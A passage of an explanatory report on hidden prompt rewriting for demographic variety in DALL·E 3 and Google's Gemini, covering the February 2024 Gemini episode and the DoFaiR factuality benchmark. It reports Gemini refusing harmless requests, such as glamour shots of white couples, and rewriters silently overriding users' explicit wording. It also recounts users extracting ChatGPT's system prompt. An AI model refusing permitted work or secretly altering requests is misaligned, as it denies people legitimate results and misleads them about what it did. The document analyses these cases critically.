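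GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, scored best after OpenAI trained it for the task. This suggests that recognising when and how to ground a prompt is a fairly narrow skill. The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent OpenAI's "idealized behavior", and the company warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 therefore doesn't mean that the system handled 64 per cent of prompts correctly. OpenAI also describes the benefit of a second model as more varied prompts, which don't guarantee more varied pictures.

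### When the rewriter adds too much

OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what a user wants. It called one recurring problem "over-grounding", in which the rewriter sometimes changed details the user had supplied or added people to a scene that needed none.

One rewritten prompt describes tiny potato kings on thrones above a land of potato farms, which is presumably what the user wanted. Another puts a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens, because the system applied a rule meant for people to a picture about potatoes.

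Adding a single word can also change more than the person it describes. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The word changed his ethnicity and transformed the blurred scenery behind him. The image model associates nationalities with places, so a rewriter that inserts "Japanese" to vary the people may also change the setting.

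This makes grounding less precise than it sounds. The developer wants to change one trait but can do so only through words, and the image model draws whatever it has learned to associate with those words. Using as few words as possible helps but doesn't eliminate the problem, which arose in the Japanese example even though only one word was added.

### The instructions behind DALL·E 3

OpenAI's description of grounding is general, but users extracted the system prompt. In October 2023, after reproducing the extraction himself, Willison published parts of a version another user had obtained in *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023). The prompt required ChatGPT to specify "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person", adjust only descriptions of humans, and keep the original prompt's intent. It also required that people in the same occupation not all share a gender or race. The Decoder printed the same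 rule on descent and gender.

The leaked extracts of the system prompt are probably right in their general content, though their exact wording isn't certain. A language model can invent a system prompt when asked for one, but Willison thought this very unlikely because these models are good at repeating text they have recently received and he knew of no leaked prompt that had proved false. The extracts also fit OpenAI's statement that it had tuned the system prompt to diversify the people in generated images.

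The rule changed within weeks. Conitzer and Leben, writing on the University of Oxford's AI ethics site, report that Leben extracted a version in December 2023 that gave all possible descents "EQUAL probability". Its examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Drawing evenly from those six labels would make a third of the people white, because "Caucasian" and "White" mean much the same thing. East Asians are not among the examples, but ChatGPT could use other labels. In the same month, Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer and got a prompt for a young East Asian man.

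The rule's aim of equal probability differs from the population weights that OpenAI had described for DALL·E 2. It also seems to conflict with another line in the rule, that choices should be "grounded in reality". In January 2024, Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the rule and that pictures of basketball players and scientists had obviously changed as a result. Conitzer and Leben do not know why OpenAI removed it.

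However, OpenAI's programming interface for DALL·E 3 was still rewriting some prompts for diversity when AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated systems, tested it between mid-March and mid-April 2024. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes what happened to a seven-word prompt about the politician Martin Häusling having dinner with staff. The rewriter made him a middle-aged Caucasian man and seated him with a Middle-Eastern woman, a Hispanic man, a Black woman and a South Asian man. Giving all five people different descents looks more like following a checklist than drawing at random, though this is only one example. A finding about ChatGPT may therefore not hold for the same image model reached another way.

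DALL·E 2 did not show users the added words. In ChatGPT, users could read the rewritten prompt by clicking on a DALL·E 3 image, but otherwise saw no sign that their words had been changed. On a phone, Willison had to turn the screen sideways first. Developers received the rewritten prompt in a field called revised_prompt. In the data behind his conversation, Willison also found a message telling ChatGPT not to list the prompts in its reply "UNDER ANY CIRCUMSTANCES". Kayser-Bril says that the regular interface did not show the rewriting, but he may have meant only that it was hidden by default, since three other accounts describe the clickable version.

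### Do the added words reach the picture?

A rewritten prompt affects the default only if the image model follows it. Spennemann (2025) tested this in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?* by comparing ChatGPT's prompts with the resulting images. He asked ChatGPT-4o for pictures of a typical librarian or curator in various kinds of library and museum, saved each prompt that ChatGPT wrote for DALL·E 3, and classified the people in the images by eye.

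DALL·E 3's picture matched the prompt in 74 of the 79 cases (94 per cent) where ChatGPT specified a man or a woman. When the prompt gave no hint of gender, DALL·E 3 drew 308 men and 104 women, so about three in four were men. (These counts come from the article's table, but its text gives 84.9 per cent.) Spennemann estimates, based on English-speaking countries, that about 70 per cent of people in these two professions are women.

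When ChatGPT wrote "male or female" in its prompts, the images were split almost evenly, with 28 men and 24 women. The sample is small, and ChatGPT chose which prompts got the phrase, so this isn't a controlled test. Another ambiguous wording, "a tailored suit or a chic dress", produced mostly men. Spennemann ran that prompt ten times and got eight men, one woman and one mixed pair. Putting the dress first made little difference.

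Clothes can also implicitly specify a person's sex. ChatGPT often mentioned a blazer without stating a sex, and 99 of 104 such pictures showed men. ChatGPT also put women in blazers when asked for women, so it may not have used the word to imply a man. Counting only explicit words such as "woman" or "Black" would therefore miss part of what a rewriter passes on to the image generator.

DALL·E 3 followed specified ages much less reliably. In a follow-up, *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, Spennemann (2025) checked 710 attributes specified in the rewritten prompts and found that DALL·E 3 drew 15.6 per cent of them wrongly. It missed only about 4 per cent of the glasses, but half of the 16 ages specified for women in cultural jobs and about a third of those for curators. Many of the errors made people look too young. Of 58 curators described as middle-aged,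 19 looked under thirty. When the image model disregards a specified age, it seems to fall back on its default of drawing young people.

ChatGPT inserted no words for race, so these studies don't show how well such words would have worked in the same system. All but seven of the 680 librarians and curators looked white. This is consistent with the removal of the diversity rule about a year earlier, and it shows that the image model's default can return almost completely when the rewriter doesn't address a trait. Asking for a "typical" librarian may have made the results more uniform than an ordinary prompt would have.

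### The same rule in two prompts

A short calculation shows why such a rule can work well on one prompt and badly on another. Let p be a group's share of the images when nobody changes the prompt. A rewriter adds a trait with probability t, and the image model draws the added trait with probability h. Among the added traits, a share q names the group in question. The rewrite takes effect in t·h of all requests, and the old default applies to the rest:

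new share = t·h·q + (1 − t·h)·p

Suppose the rewriter always triggers (t = 1), the image model follows the added words nine times in ten (h = 0.9), and half the added words specify women (q = 0.5). This h is close to what Spennemann found for sex. The two starting shares below are invented.

- For "an engineer", the unaltered model draws women 14 per cent of the time. The new share is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 46 per cent.
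- For "an officer in Nelson's navy", it draws women 2 per cent of the time. The new share is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 45 per cent.

The rewriter does the same thing in both cases. The first result is a success for someone who wants a balanced picture of engineering, but the second puts women in nearly half of the pictures of a naval officer corps that was male.

The rewrite reduces the gap between the two shares from 12 percentage points to little more than 1. It shrinks any such gap to 1 − t·h of its original size, here a tenth. The low share of women among engineers may come mostly from skewed training data, and the low share among the officers from history, but p does not reflect the cause, so the rule overrides both. An image model that follows prompts more reliably makes this worse, since at h = 1 both prompts would give exactly 50 per cent.

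Changing the mix of added words only reduces the error. If the rewriter chose evenly among six descents, a group that made up 2 per cent of the images for a historical prompt would still rise to about 15 per cent. How often the trigger fires matters more. If it fired on only one in ten requests for the naval officer, women would make up about 6 per cent of the images, and if it never fired, their share would stay at 2 per cent. The rewriter must therefore detect when the context already determines a trait, which Google's Gemini failed to do in February 2024.

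The rule causes a different problem when a picture contains several people. OpenAI instructed the rewriter to specify a descent for each person. If it drew one of six descents at random for each member of a family of four, all four would share a descent in only one picture in 216, on average. Members of real families share a descent much more often than that. The language model may well ignore the instruction when the prompt describes a family, in which case the result again depends on the model rather than the rule.

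The formula also treats h as fixed, but real models are less regular. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary occupation prompts with versions meant to diversify the results. With the altered prompts, DALL·E 3 showed only women as chief executives and software engineers. Grok-2, xAI's image model, often did the same for those jobs and for teachers. The formula can't give such a result with an even mix of added words, because the new share always lies between p and q. The altered wording probably pushed each picture towards a woman, instead of asking for a man in some and a woman in others.

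### Why developers do it anyway

Rewriting is practical because a developer can edit a system prompt and see the effect at once, without new data or retraining. OpenAI's diversity rule appeared, changed and disappeared within a few months while the product stayed in use. Rewriting also doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) uses prompts alone to move an image generator towards a demographic mix declared in advance. In its demonstration, pictures of librarians and social workers, which had mostly shown women, became more mixed by gender.

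The same rewriting step also serves other purposes. OpenAI used it to remove the names of public figures, so a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele in Hawaii became one for "a political leader". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* lists safety, diversity and image quality as reasons for rewriting. DALL·E 3 drew better from long prompts, so passing on users' exact words would have given most people worse pictures.

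Users had not agreed to this rewriting and could not refuse it. OpenAI told developers in *What's new with DALL·E-3?* that GPT-4 would rewrite all of their prompts and that they could not switch this off. Microsoft also gave its customers no way to disable or customise it. Developers could only add instructions to the rewriter in the prompt, which OpenAI said could keep the result close to the original, but this did not always work. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer whose complaint was about visual clutter rather than race had added "Do not revise my prompt", and the system revised it anyway.

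Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user", and call the practice "shadow prompting", a term they borrow from the writer Eryk Salvaggio. Sandra Wachter of Oxford made a related point to New Scientist in 2022, calling the DALL·E 2 technique a sticking plaster that makes the system seem less biased without changing the society behind the data. The evidence supports the objection that the model itself was not fixed, because nearly everyone in Spennemann's pictures was white when ChatGPT's prompts stopped mentioning ethnicity. It seems a lot to expect either prompt rewriting or retraining to change the wider society.

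Lack of consent can't be the whole objection to hidden rewriting. A rewriter that picks the sex of "a doctor" is only filling in a detail the user left out, and no one consented to the default that came out of the training data either. A developer who retrained the model to draw equal numbers of male and female doctors would also change what users get without asking them.

That defence holds only when the rewriter fills in details the user left open. A request for potato kings doesn't leave open whether a Filipino man should be among them, and a request for an officer in Nelson's navy already specifies a good deal about who he was. In such cases the system replaces part of the request. A user who doesn't see the new prompt can't tell that this has happened, and may reasonably conclude that the image model made an error or that they should have worded the request differently. They might then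 add detail to a prompt that was already clear, and the rewriter would process that version too.

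## What happened with Gemini in February 2024?

In February 2024, Google's Gemini assistant generated pictures of America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within days of the complaints spreading, and kept the feature off for six months. Most of what the public saw came from users' screenshots, and Google explained the fault only in general terms, so some popular accounts of the episode are not fully supported by the evidence.

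### From launch to return

Raghavan wrote on 23 February that the feature had launched three weeks earlier, around the beginning of the month. Google was still calling the assistant Bard at that point and renamed it Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). A separate image model, Imagen 2, generated the pictures, as DALL·E 3 did in ChatGPT.

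Complaints multiplied on X in the week of 19 February. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced two of the pictures with their prompts, one for "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and the other for an illustration of a German soldier in 1943. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reported that other pictures showed a woman as pope, and Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reported that some showed Vikings who weren't white. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, spread the posts further. The Associated Press quoted him decrying Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming".

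Google first responded on Wednesday 21 February. Its communications team wrote on X that Gemini generates a wide range of people, which is "generally a good thing because people around the world use it", but that it was getting historical images wrong. Jack Krawczyk, the senior director in charge of the product, wrote that Google would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the system for historical ones. Google did not mention refusals that day.

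On Thursday morning Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and promised an improved version "soon". The pause may at first have covered more than people, because Gemini refused every image that Popular Science requested that morning. Raghavan apologized on Friday.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on Tuesday 27 February that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called completely unacceptable. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Google confirmed the memo was real. By then users were also complaining about Gemini's written answers. In one widely shared example, a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini answered that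 it was difficult to say. Fortune (2024) blamed the affair for a $90 billion sell-off in the shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, though other factors may have contributed.

Pichai had hoped to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took until the end of August. Google's *New in Gemini*, which SiliconANGLE (2024) dates to 28 August, announced that images of people would return over the following days with a new image model, Imagen 3. At first only paying subscribers could generate them, and only in English. Google still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, any images of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It listed technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures), but did not explain how the new version would treat race or history. It told users they could ask Gemini to change the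 first image if it was wrong.

### Two failures

The complaints mixed two failures. In some cases Gemini varied people's race or sex although the context had already settled both. In others it refused to draw anyone. The refusals can't have caused the images of racially diverse Nazis, because a refusal produces no image, so at most the two failures had a common cause. Casey Newton conflated them in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* when he wrote that prompt rewriting had caused the refusals to depict white men, and that these refusals had led to the Nazi images.

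The first failure resembles the invented example of the officer in Nelson's navy. The medieval king is a worse case because the user had explicitly asked for historical accuracy, so the system did not have to infer that history mattered.

Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* gives the clearest example of the second failure. Users asked for a "glamour shot" of a couple, changing only the word for the couple's ethnicity or nationality. The request worked for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not for white ones. Many Jewish people and South Africans are white, so Gemini was apparently reacting to the word "white" rather than to how the couple would look.

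The same user could run into both failures. When an Engadget reporter asked for popes throughout the ages, Gemini showed people of colour. The reporter then asked for historically accurate popes, the kind of correction Google later recommended to users in August, and Gemini refused.

Raghavan explained the two failures separately. He wrote that Google's tuning for variety had overlooked "cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of popes and soldiers. He also wrote that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and had refused harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. This only partly explains the refusals to draw white couples, because a model that was merely too cautious would have refused couples of every description. To refuse only the white ones, it must have treated "white" as a more sensitive word than "Chinese",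 and Raghavan did not explain why it would. He wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

He added that this caution grew "over time", so the refusals may have been rarer at launch. He did not say what had changed. One possibility is that a language model instructed to vary people's descent refuses a request for two white people because the request conflicts with its instructions. If so, the two failures had a common cause, but this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why requests for Chinese couples went through.

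Some users made a third complaint, that they had explicitly asked for a white person and received a picture of someone else. This complaint has the weakest evidence of the three. If true, it is worse than the historical errors, because following an explicit request requires no knowledge of history.

### How good is the evidence for the pictures?

The pictures spread as screenshots, which may leave out earlier parts of a conversation. AP could not verify which prompts had produced the Black founding father or the Black and Asian soldiers. Popular Science could not reproduce some users' claims that the problem extended beyond historical figures, and advised scepticism about them. That result may mean little if the magazine tried only on Thursday, when Gemini was refusing everything. Popular Science also noted that other journalists had seen Gemini refuse to draw Black people as well as white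 people, which conflicts with the claim that it refused only white people.

At least one well-known screenshot was challenged on X, where volunteers can attach notes to misleading posts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves the note, dated 21 February. Its writer pointed out that Gemini's reply in the screenshot promised a picture "that incorporates the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", and concluded that the user had asked for diversity. The writer also argued that the screen showed signs of an edited prompt.

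The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because a language model may not be told who wrote each part of its prompt. If software had added words such as "diverse ethnicities", the model might well attribute them to the user, and its reply would then be evidence of hidden rewriting, not against it. The argument about the edited prompt does not have this problem, but it shows only that the user could have changed the request, not that they did.

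Journalists' own tests are better evidence, but their results conflict. Engadget asked for "America's founding fathers" and got people of colour. Robertson's *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* reports that the same request on 21 February returned groups made up almost entirely of white men in wigs. If the system had been adding a random descent for each person, it would hardly ever have produced such groups by chance. Either the system did not add variety every time, or Google had already changed something. The second is quite possible, since Google announced that day that it was working on an immediate fix.

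AP's tests on Friday 23 February suggest that the excessive caution extended beyond race. Gemini declined to generate images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. Google had paused images of people by then, which could explain some of these refusals, but in one case the chatbot's stated reason was to avoid the "trivialization of sensitive topics".

Both failures almost certainly happened, since Google admitted to inaccurate pictures and unintended refusals, but the evidence doesn't show how often. People had little reason to share accurate pictures, such as one of a white Founding Father, so the screenshots can't be used to estimate a rate. The journalists each ran only a handful of prompts.

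### What Google confirmed about the mechanism

Google confirmed that it had "tuned" the feature to produce variety and that the pictures came from Imagen 2. It did not say what the tuning involved.

Engineers often use "tuned" to mean further training, which changes the model itself, but OpenAI also used the term for editing ChatGPT's system prompt. Commentators described Gemini's tuning in three ways, all compatible with Raghavan's wording. In the article on Michigan Public's site, NPR's Bobby Allyn changed Raghavan's "tuned" to "fine-tuned", which normally means further training. Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery blamed overuse of RLHF, a form of preference tuning. Ars Technica suggested that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts before they reached the image model.

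Most people have concluded that the system inserted words into users' prompts. This is probably right, but there is little direct evidence, and it comes mainly from Gemini itself. Ars Technica cited a user on X who claimed to have persuaded the assistant to describe how the system worked. Ars Technica found the description consistent with what it knew about system prompts.

A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. Willison's argument for trusting the leaked DALL·E 3 instructions works less well when a model describes a process than when it repeats a system prompt word for word. The model's training data may include descriptions of similar systems, so it can produce a plausible description without knowing how its own system works. Newton asked Gemini why chatbots modify prompts to introduce diversity, and it gave a sensible answer that matched much of what he had already written.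 But he assumed the practice in his question, so the answer doesn't show that Gemini's own software did it.

In *Google’s AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, Albergotti (2024) also summarised a Bloomberg report as finding that the problem stemmed from changing users' prompts without their knowledge. In his summary, he names no source inside Google and adds that the modified prompts "may have led to" the unexpected results. This is some support, but it is much weaker than the evidence for DALL·E 2, where a company spokesperson confirmed the practice.

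The indirect evidence that Google used hidden rewriting is better. OpenAI had done so since 2022, and Ars Technica had seen signs of it in Meta's image generator in December 2023. Google was building a similar product under similar pressure, so a similar method would have been natural. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's "underlying AI models". He may only have been protecting the reputation of Google's other products, but his remark fits a fault in the software around Imagen 2 better than one in Imagen 2 itself.

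While the feature was running, outsiders could have tested whether Gemini was adding words to prompts or using a retrained image model. A prompt for a person holding a sign had exposed the added words in DALL·E 2. If Gemini worked the same way, "South Asian" might have appeared on the sign, but a retrained image model would have had no extra words to paint. Outsiders could also have sent the same historical prompts directly to Imagen 2, without the Gemini assistant. If the Founding Fathers had come out white, the variety must have come from the assistant.

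### A reasonable policy with a missing exception

Google said the policy was sound but its implementation had failed to allow for exceptions. Newton defended the policy more fully. He argued that a chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it or what kind of people they expect to see, so if it offers several different people, the user is more likely to find a suitable one on the first try. Rewriting prompts also compensates for training data that underrepresents many groups. On this view, Google had only forgotten that some questions about race have a historical answer. Newton thought the refusals were a bug, and Raghavan agreed in a post the next day.

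The pictures support this reading. It's hard to think of a political programme that pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms would serve. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) mentions that a request for a US senator in the 1800s also produced people of colour, and pictures like these make the past look fairer than it was. Ars Technica noted The Verge's objection that some of the images in effect erased the history of racial and sexual discrimination. People who care about diversity have as much reason to dislike that as anyone. A rule that nobody had thought through would produce such pictures without anyone intending it.

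OpenAI's DALL·E had similar problems. Albergotti tested it after the Gemini affair and found that it refused to create a beautiful white model. When he asked for a beautiful Black model, it drew women who weren't Black. Yet it drew a group of orthopaedic surgeons as five white men, even though the leaked instructions required variety within an occupation. These results suggest that image generators are difficult to control through general instructions, and that Gemini's faults need no explanation specific to Google.

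The statistician and writer Nate Silver disagreed that this was an error. In a post that Thompson quoted, he wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed", and that drawing groups such as Vikings or National Hockey League players was "the base case, not an edge case". He has a point about Vikings, because anyone testing a system that varies race would soon think to try a historical group. So if the designers wrote no exception, the software worked as designed.

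The disagreement over the hockey players is different, because they are not a historical group and Raghavan himself used football players as an example of an open prompt. Someone who thinks a picture of professional hockey players should look like the actual league will object to Google's policy even where it works as intended. For that person, an exception for historical prompts would have fixed only the most embarrassing cases.

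### The company's politics

Musk and many conservative commentators saw the pictures as proof that Google was biased against white people. Some accounts claimed that Google was deliberately trying to remove white people from Gemini's images, a claim Popular Science called an unfounded conspiracy theory. Politics could have mattered even if the raters, engineers and managers had no such intent. They may have shared so many assumptions that nobody saw the problem, or nobody wanted to be the one to mention it.

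Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, make this case with testimony from former employees. Some reported that Google discouraged them from hiring white men, and that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI groups, said that the model reflected the people who had trained it. If engineers had to consider the effect of every change on diversity and nobody had to consider historical accuracy, one would expect the product to fail in this direction.

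The testimony is about the company rather than Gemini. The most prominent witness, Shaun Maguire, worked at Google Ventures, the company's venture capital arm, and left in 2019, more than four years before the launch. Google Ventures called his account "baseless and factually inaccurate". He and another named former employee, David Kiferbaum, mostly described hiring and promotion. Their experience may explain what Google's staff felt able to say, but neither described anyone designing or testing the image generator.

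Thompson at first accused Google of timidity, because it seemed willing to falsify history to avoid bad press. A few days later he argued that a merely frightened company would not have put out Gemini's written answers. These included refusals to help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and a claim that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had caused more harm. He concluded that some Google employees were using the company to carry out a political programme, and that Google should get rid of them.

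The written answers are the best evidence for this reading, because no rule for varying the people in pictures could have produced them. But they don't show that anyone intended the slant. According to Quartz, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases", that this was unintentional, and that thorough testing of ChatGPT or Musk's Grok would turn up similar answers. Brin had an interest in saying so, but if he was right about the other models, the slant came from something the companies had in common, such as their training data or their raters, and Google's internal culture explains less than Thompson thought.

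Politicians also made the charge of bias, in letters published by the Montana Department of Justice and the Office of Senator Lummis. Silver objected that a few engineers and executives at a very large company could shape what the public sees. His argument depends less on what Google's staff believed, because it would be just as true if the pictures had leaned the other way or the fault had been an honest mistake.

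### A rushed launch

Brin thought the pictures were mostly the result of a lack of thorough testing. "We definitely messed up on the image generation", he said in the video that Fortune quoted. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Newton a similar explanation. He thought the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available.

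Google already knew about the risks. According to AP, the original Imagen researchers decided not to release a public demo in 2022, partly because of concerns about social bias and exclusion. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and Google hurried to catch up.

Several former employees have described the rush, though mostly for the text chatbot, Bard. An anonymous source told Fox Business (*Former Google employee*) that reviewers had judged Bard unsafe, and that a director edited the reviewers' responses before sending them to the leadership. The director argued that Bard was only a preview, and that previews did not usually go through such reviews. The source also said that nobody could force the generative AI team to work with the company's fairness specialists, who reported to different managers. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and gave an inaccurate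 picture of its launches.

The Fox Business source said that Google had stopped caring about fairness in order to catch up with ChatGPT, while Block's and Reingold's sources said that it cared more about diversity than about its products. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can require variety in its pictures and still leave out the specialists who know how such a requirement can go wrong.

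Wired reported, according to Android Authority, that employees who tested an uncensored version of the image generator before launch found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time and urged the product team to block all pictures of people.

This report helps explain why Gemini failed in the direction it did. Testers had told the product team about a default that linked dark skin with crime, and a team that fixes the problems it hears about will push the other way. This requires no political motive, although politics might influence which problems testers look for. The report also slightly weakens Brin's version, because some testing evidently took place and found something serious. Google may have tested for only one kind of error, or it may not have waited to fix what the testers found.

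Haste can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the flaw itself. Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis because the exception was missing, and no one caught them because the release was rushed. A political explanation would have to account for something more, such as why people who saw such images before launch let them through, if anyone did.

### What would separate the explanations

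The best evidence would be Google's actual instructions to Gemini, if the system used any, or otherwise the training examples. If Google told the system to vary people's traits only when neither the user nor the context had determined them, the policy was reasonable and the model failed to follow it. If there was no such condition, the designers overlooked it or didn't want it. An instruction to avoid drawing white people or to refuse requests for them would confirm the political reading, at least for the refusals.

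The prompts Google used for testing before launch would also be informative. If they covered doctors and chief executives but no historical figures, such as popes or Vikings, the testing was too narrow. If they did include historical figures and someone approved the results anyway, the reason would matter. A written record might show whether that person was trying to meet a launch deadline or wanted users to see those images. Pichai's remedies included a better launch process and more testing, which suggests that Google's leaders mainly blamed the testing. But he also promised new product guidelines, so they must have thought the existing ones needed some improvement.

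Testing the February system with other groups would have shown whether its rule applied equally to all of them. If it did, requests for Zulu warriors or Japanese samurai should have produced some white ones. If those groups came out historically accurate while the Vikings did not, the rule applied differently to white groups. To check whether the refusals were also uneven, someone would have had to request an image of a couple many times for each of a dozen ethnicities and count the refusals.

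Screenshots are a poor substitute for such a count, because a neutral rule can produce sets of pictures that look as if a rule had excluded white people. Block and Reingold reproduced one such set, of popes, Nazis, knights and Founding Fathers, in which every person was a person of colour. If a neutral rule chose evenly among six descents, only one of which was white, four pictures of one person each would include no white person 48 per cent of the time. Sixteen such pictures, four for each prompt, would include none about 5 per cent of the time. Many thousands of people were trying Gemini that week, so plenty would have got such a set by luck and had good reason to post it.

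It is unclear why the pause lasted six months. Ars Technica suggested that Google could tell the system not to add diversity to historical subjects, and a change like that to a system prompt takes minutes. The problem may have required more than changing a few lines of instructions, or distinguishing historical prompts from open ones may have been harder than it sounded. Google may also just have preferred to wait for Imagen 3 and avoid taking the same risk again.

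## Can variety be added without overriding history or the user?

The Gemini screenshots showed that a system tuned for variety can falsify history, but not how often this happens. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, measures demographic factuality, or how closely the demographics of the people in a picture match those of the people who took part in the real event.

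### How DoFaiR works

Each of DoFaiR's 756 entries pairs a historical event with a role in it and lists which groups filled that role. Of these, 600 concern race and 156 concern gender. The language model GPT-4o did most of the work of building them:

1. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for famous events in six regions of the world and eleven periods since 1700, with three groups of participants for each. They varied which race or gender was to be in the majority.
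2. GPT-4o wrote search queries about who belonged to each group, and software retrieved passages from Wikipedia.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and recorded the dominant race or gender and every race or gender involved, citing its evidence.
4. The researchers removed answers without evidence and sampled the rest evenly across the six regions.

Two volunteers then checked 130 entries and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

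The test prompt asks an image model for "faces of the representative people" in a role. A classifier called FairFace finds each face in the picture and assigns it one of seven races and one of two genders. Four metrics compare the result with the labels:

- Dominant accuracy checks whether the most common group in the picture was also the most common in the event.
- Involved accuracy goes through all the possible groups. A group counts as correct if it took part and appears in the picture, or if it did neither.
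- Involved F-1 scores the groups that took part separately from those that did not, so the many absent groups count for less.
- Diversity divergence is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the event, divided by the number of possible groups. The ideal is zero.

If only white men took part and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian men, it correctly includes or leaves out five of the seven races. Its involved accuracy is therefore 71 per cent, and its divergence is two sevenths, or 29 per cent. Divergence compares only the number of groups, so it means little without the accuracy scores. A picture showing only Black men would also have an involved accuracy of 71 per cent, but its divergence would be zero, the best possible score.

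### The cost of asking for variety

Wan and colleagues tested two diversity instructions. One, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, specifies people "from diverse racial groups". The other comes from Bansal and colleagues (2022), who studied whether image models respond to ethical statements in a prompt. It adds the condition "if all individuals can be" such a participant "irrespective of their skin color or races". This is a statement of principle, not a direct request for a mixed group.

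For race in DALL·E 3, involved accuracy fell from 64.9 per cent at baseline to 56.6 per cent with the first instruction and 56.4 per cent with the second. Dominant accuracy fell by about five points. In Stable Diffusion it fell by only one or two points, perhaps because that model follows prompts less closely.

Involved accuracy favours pictures with few groups in them. The average event in DoFaiR involved only 2.3 of the seven races, so omitting a group is usually correct. A generator that drew a single white person for every prompt would score about 72 per cent (calculated from DoFaiR's counts), well above DALL·E 3's score.

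Counting the right and wrong groups is therefore more informative, and the counts can be worked out from the published averages if every entry has equal weight. At baseline, the average picture showed 1.7 races that took part and 1.9 that did not. With the diversity instructions, the number of wrong races rose to about 2.5 or 2.6, while the number of right ones hardly changed.

The baseline pictures already contained many wrong races, and some of these are probably classifier errors. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared FairFace with human labels on 100 generated images and reported 1.87 per cent for gender and 19.63 per cent for race. They call these figures accuracies, but their conclusions make sense only if the figures are error rates. At that rate, if its errors are independent, FairFace will assign the wrong race to at least one man in 58 per cent of pictures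 of four white men. Such errors affect all the prompts, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between prompts.

The baseline may also have included hidden diversity instructions. Wan and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's programming interface, where, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before DALL·E 3 generated an image. Baum and Villasenor's *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) found that, in March and April of that year, the rewriter turned "a group of rich people" into a "diverse group" but added no such word to "rich people". DoFaiR's request for "representative people" might also have led the rewriter to add diversity wording. If so, DALL·E 3 would have been more accurate with an unaltered prompt, and the reported fall of about eight points understates how much accuracy is lost by asking for variety.

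Testers could have read the rewritten prompts. They could also have asked the rewriter to use their words "AS-IS", as OpenAI's documentation recommended, according to the forum post *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*. Nobody can repeat the experiment now because OpenAI has withdrawn DALL·E 3 and Microsoft retired its version on 4 March 2026.

The gender results almost certainly contain a copying error, because DALL·E 3's four scores for the instruction adapted from Bianchi and colleagues match Stable Diffusion's to the second decimal place. The paper's headline figure, a 182 per cent rise in diversity divergence, is the average of 57 per cent for race and 307 per cent for gender, so it depends partly on the suspect gender scores. The race results don't have this problem and are enough to show that the instructions made pictures less accurate.

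### Looking up who was there

Wan and colleagues also propose a remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention. It has three steps:

1. A language model answers a question about the racial or gender mix of the people in the event. In one version it relies on what it learned in training. In the other, software first retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and the model answers from those.
2. The language model turns its answer into an instruction for the image generator.
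3. Software adds this instruction to the prompt, which still contains the request for diversity, and DALL·E 3 draws the picture.

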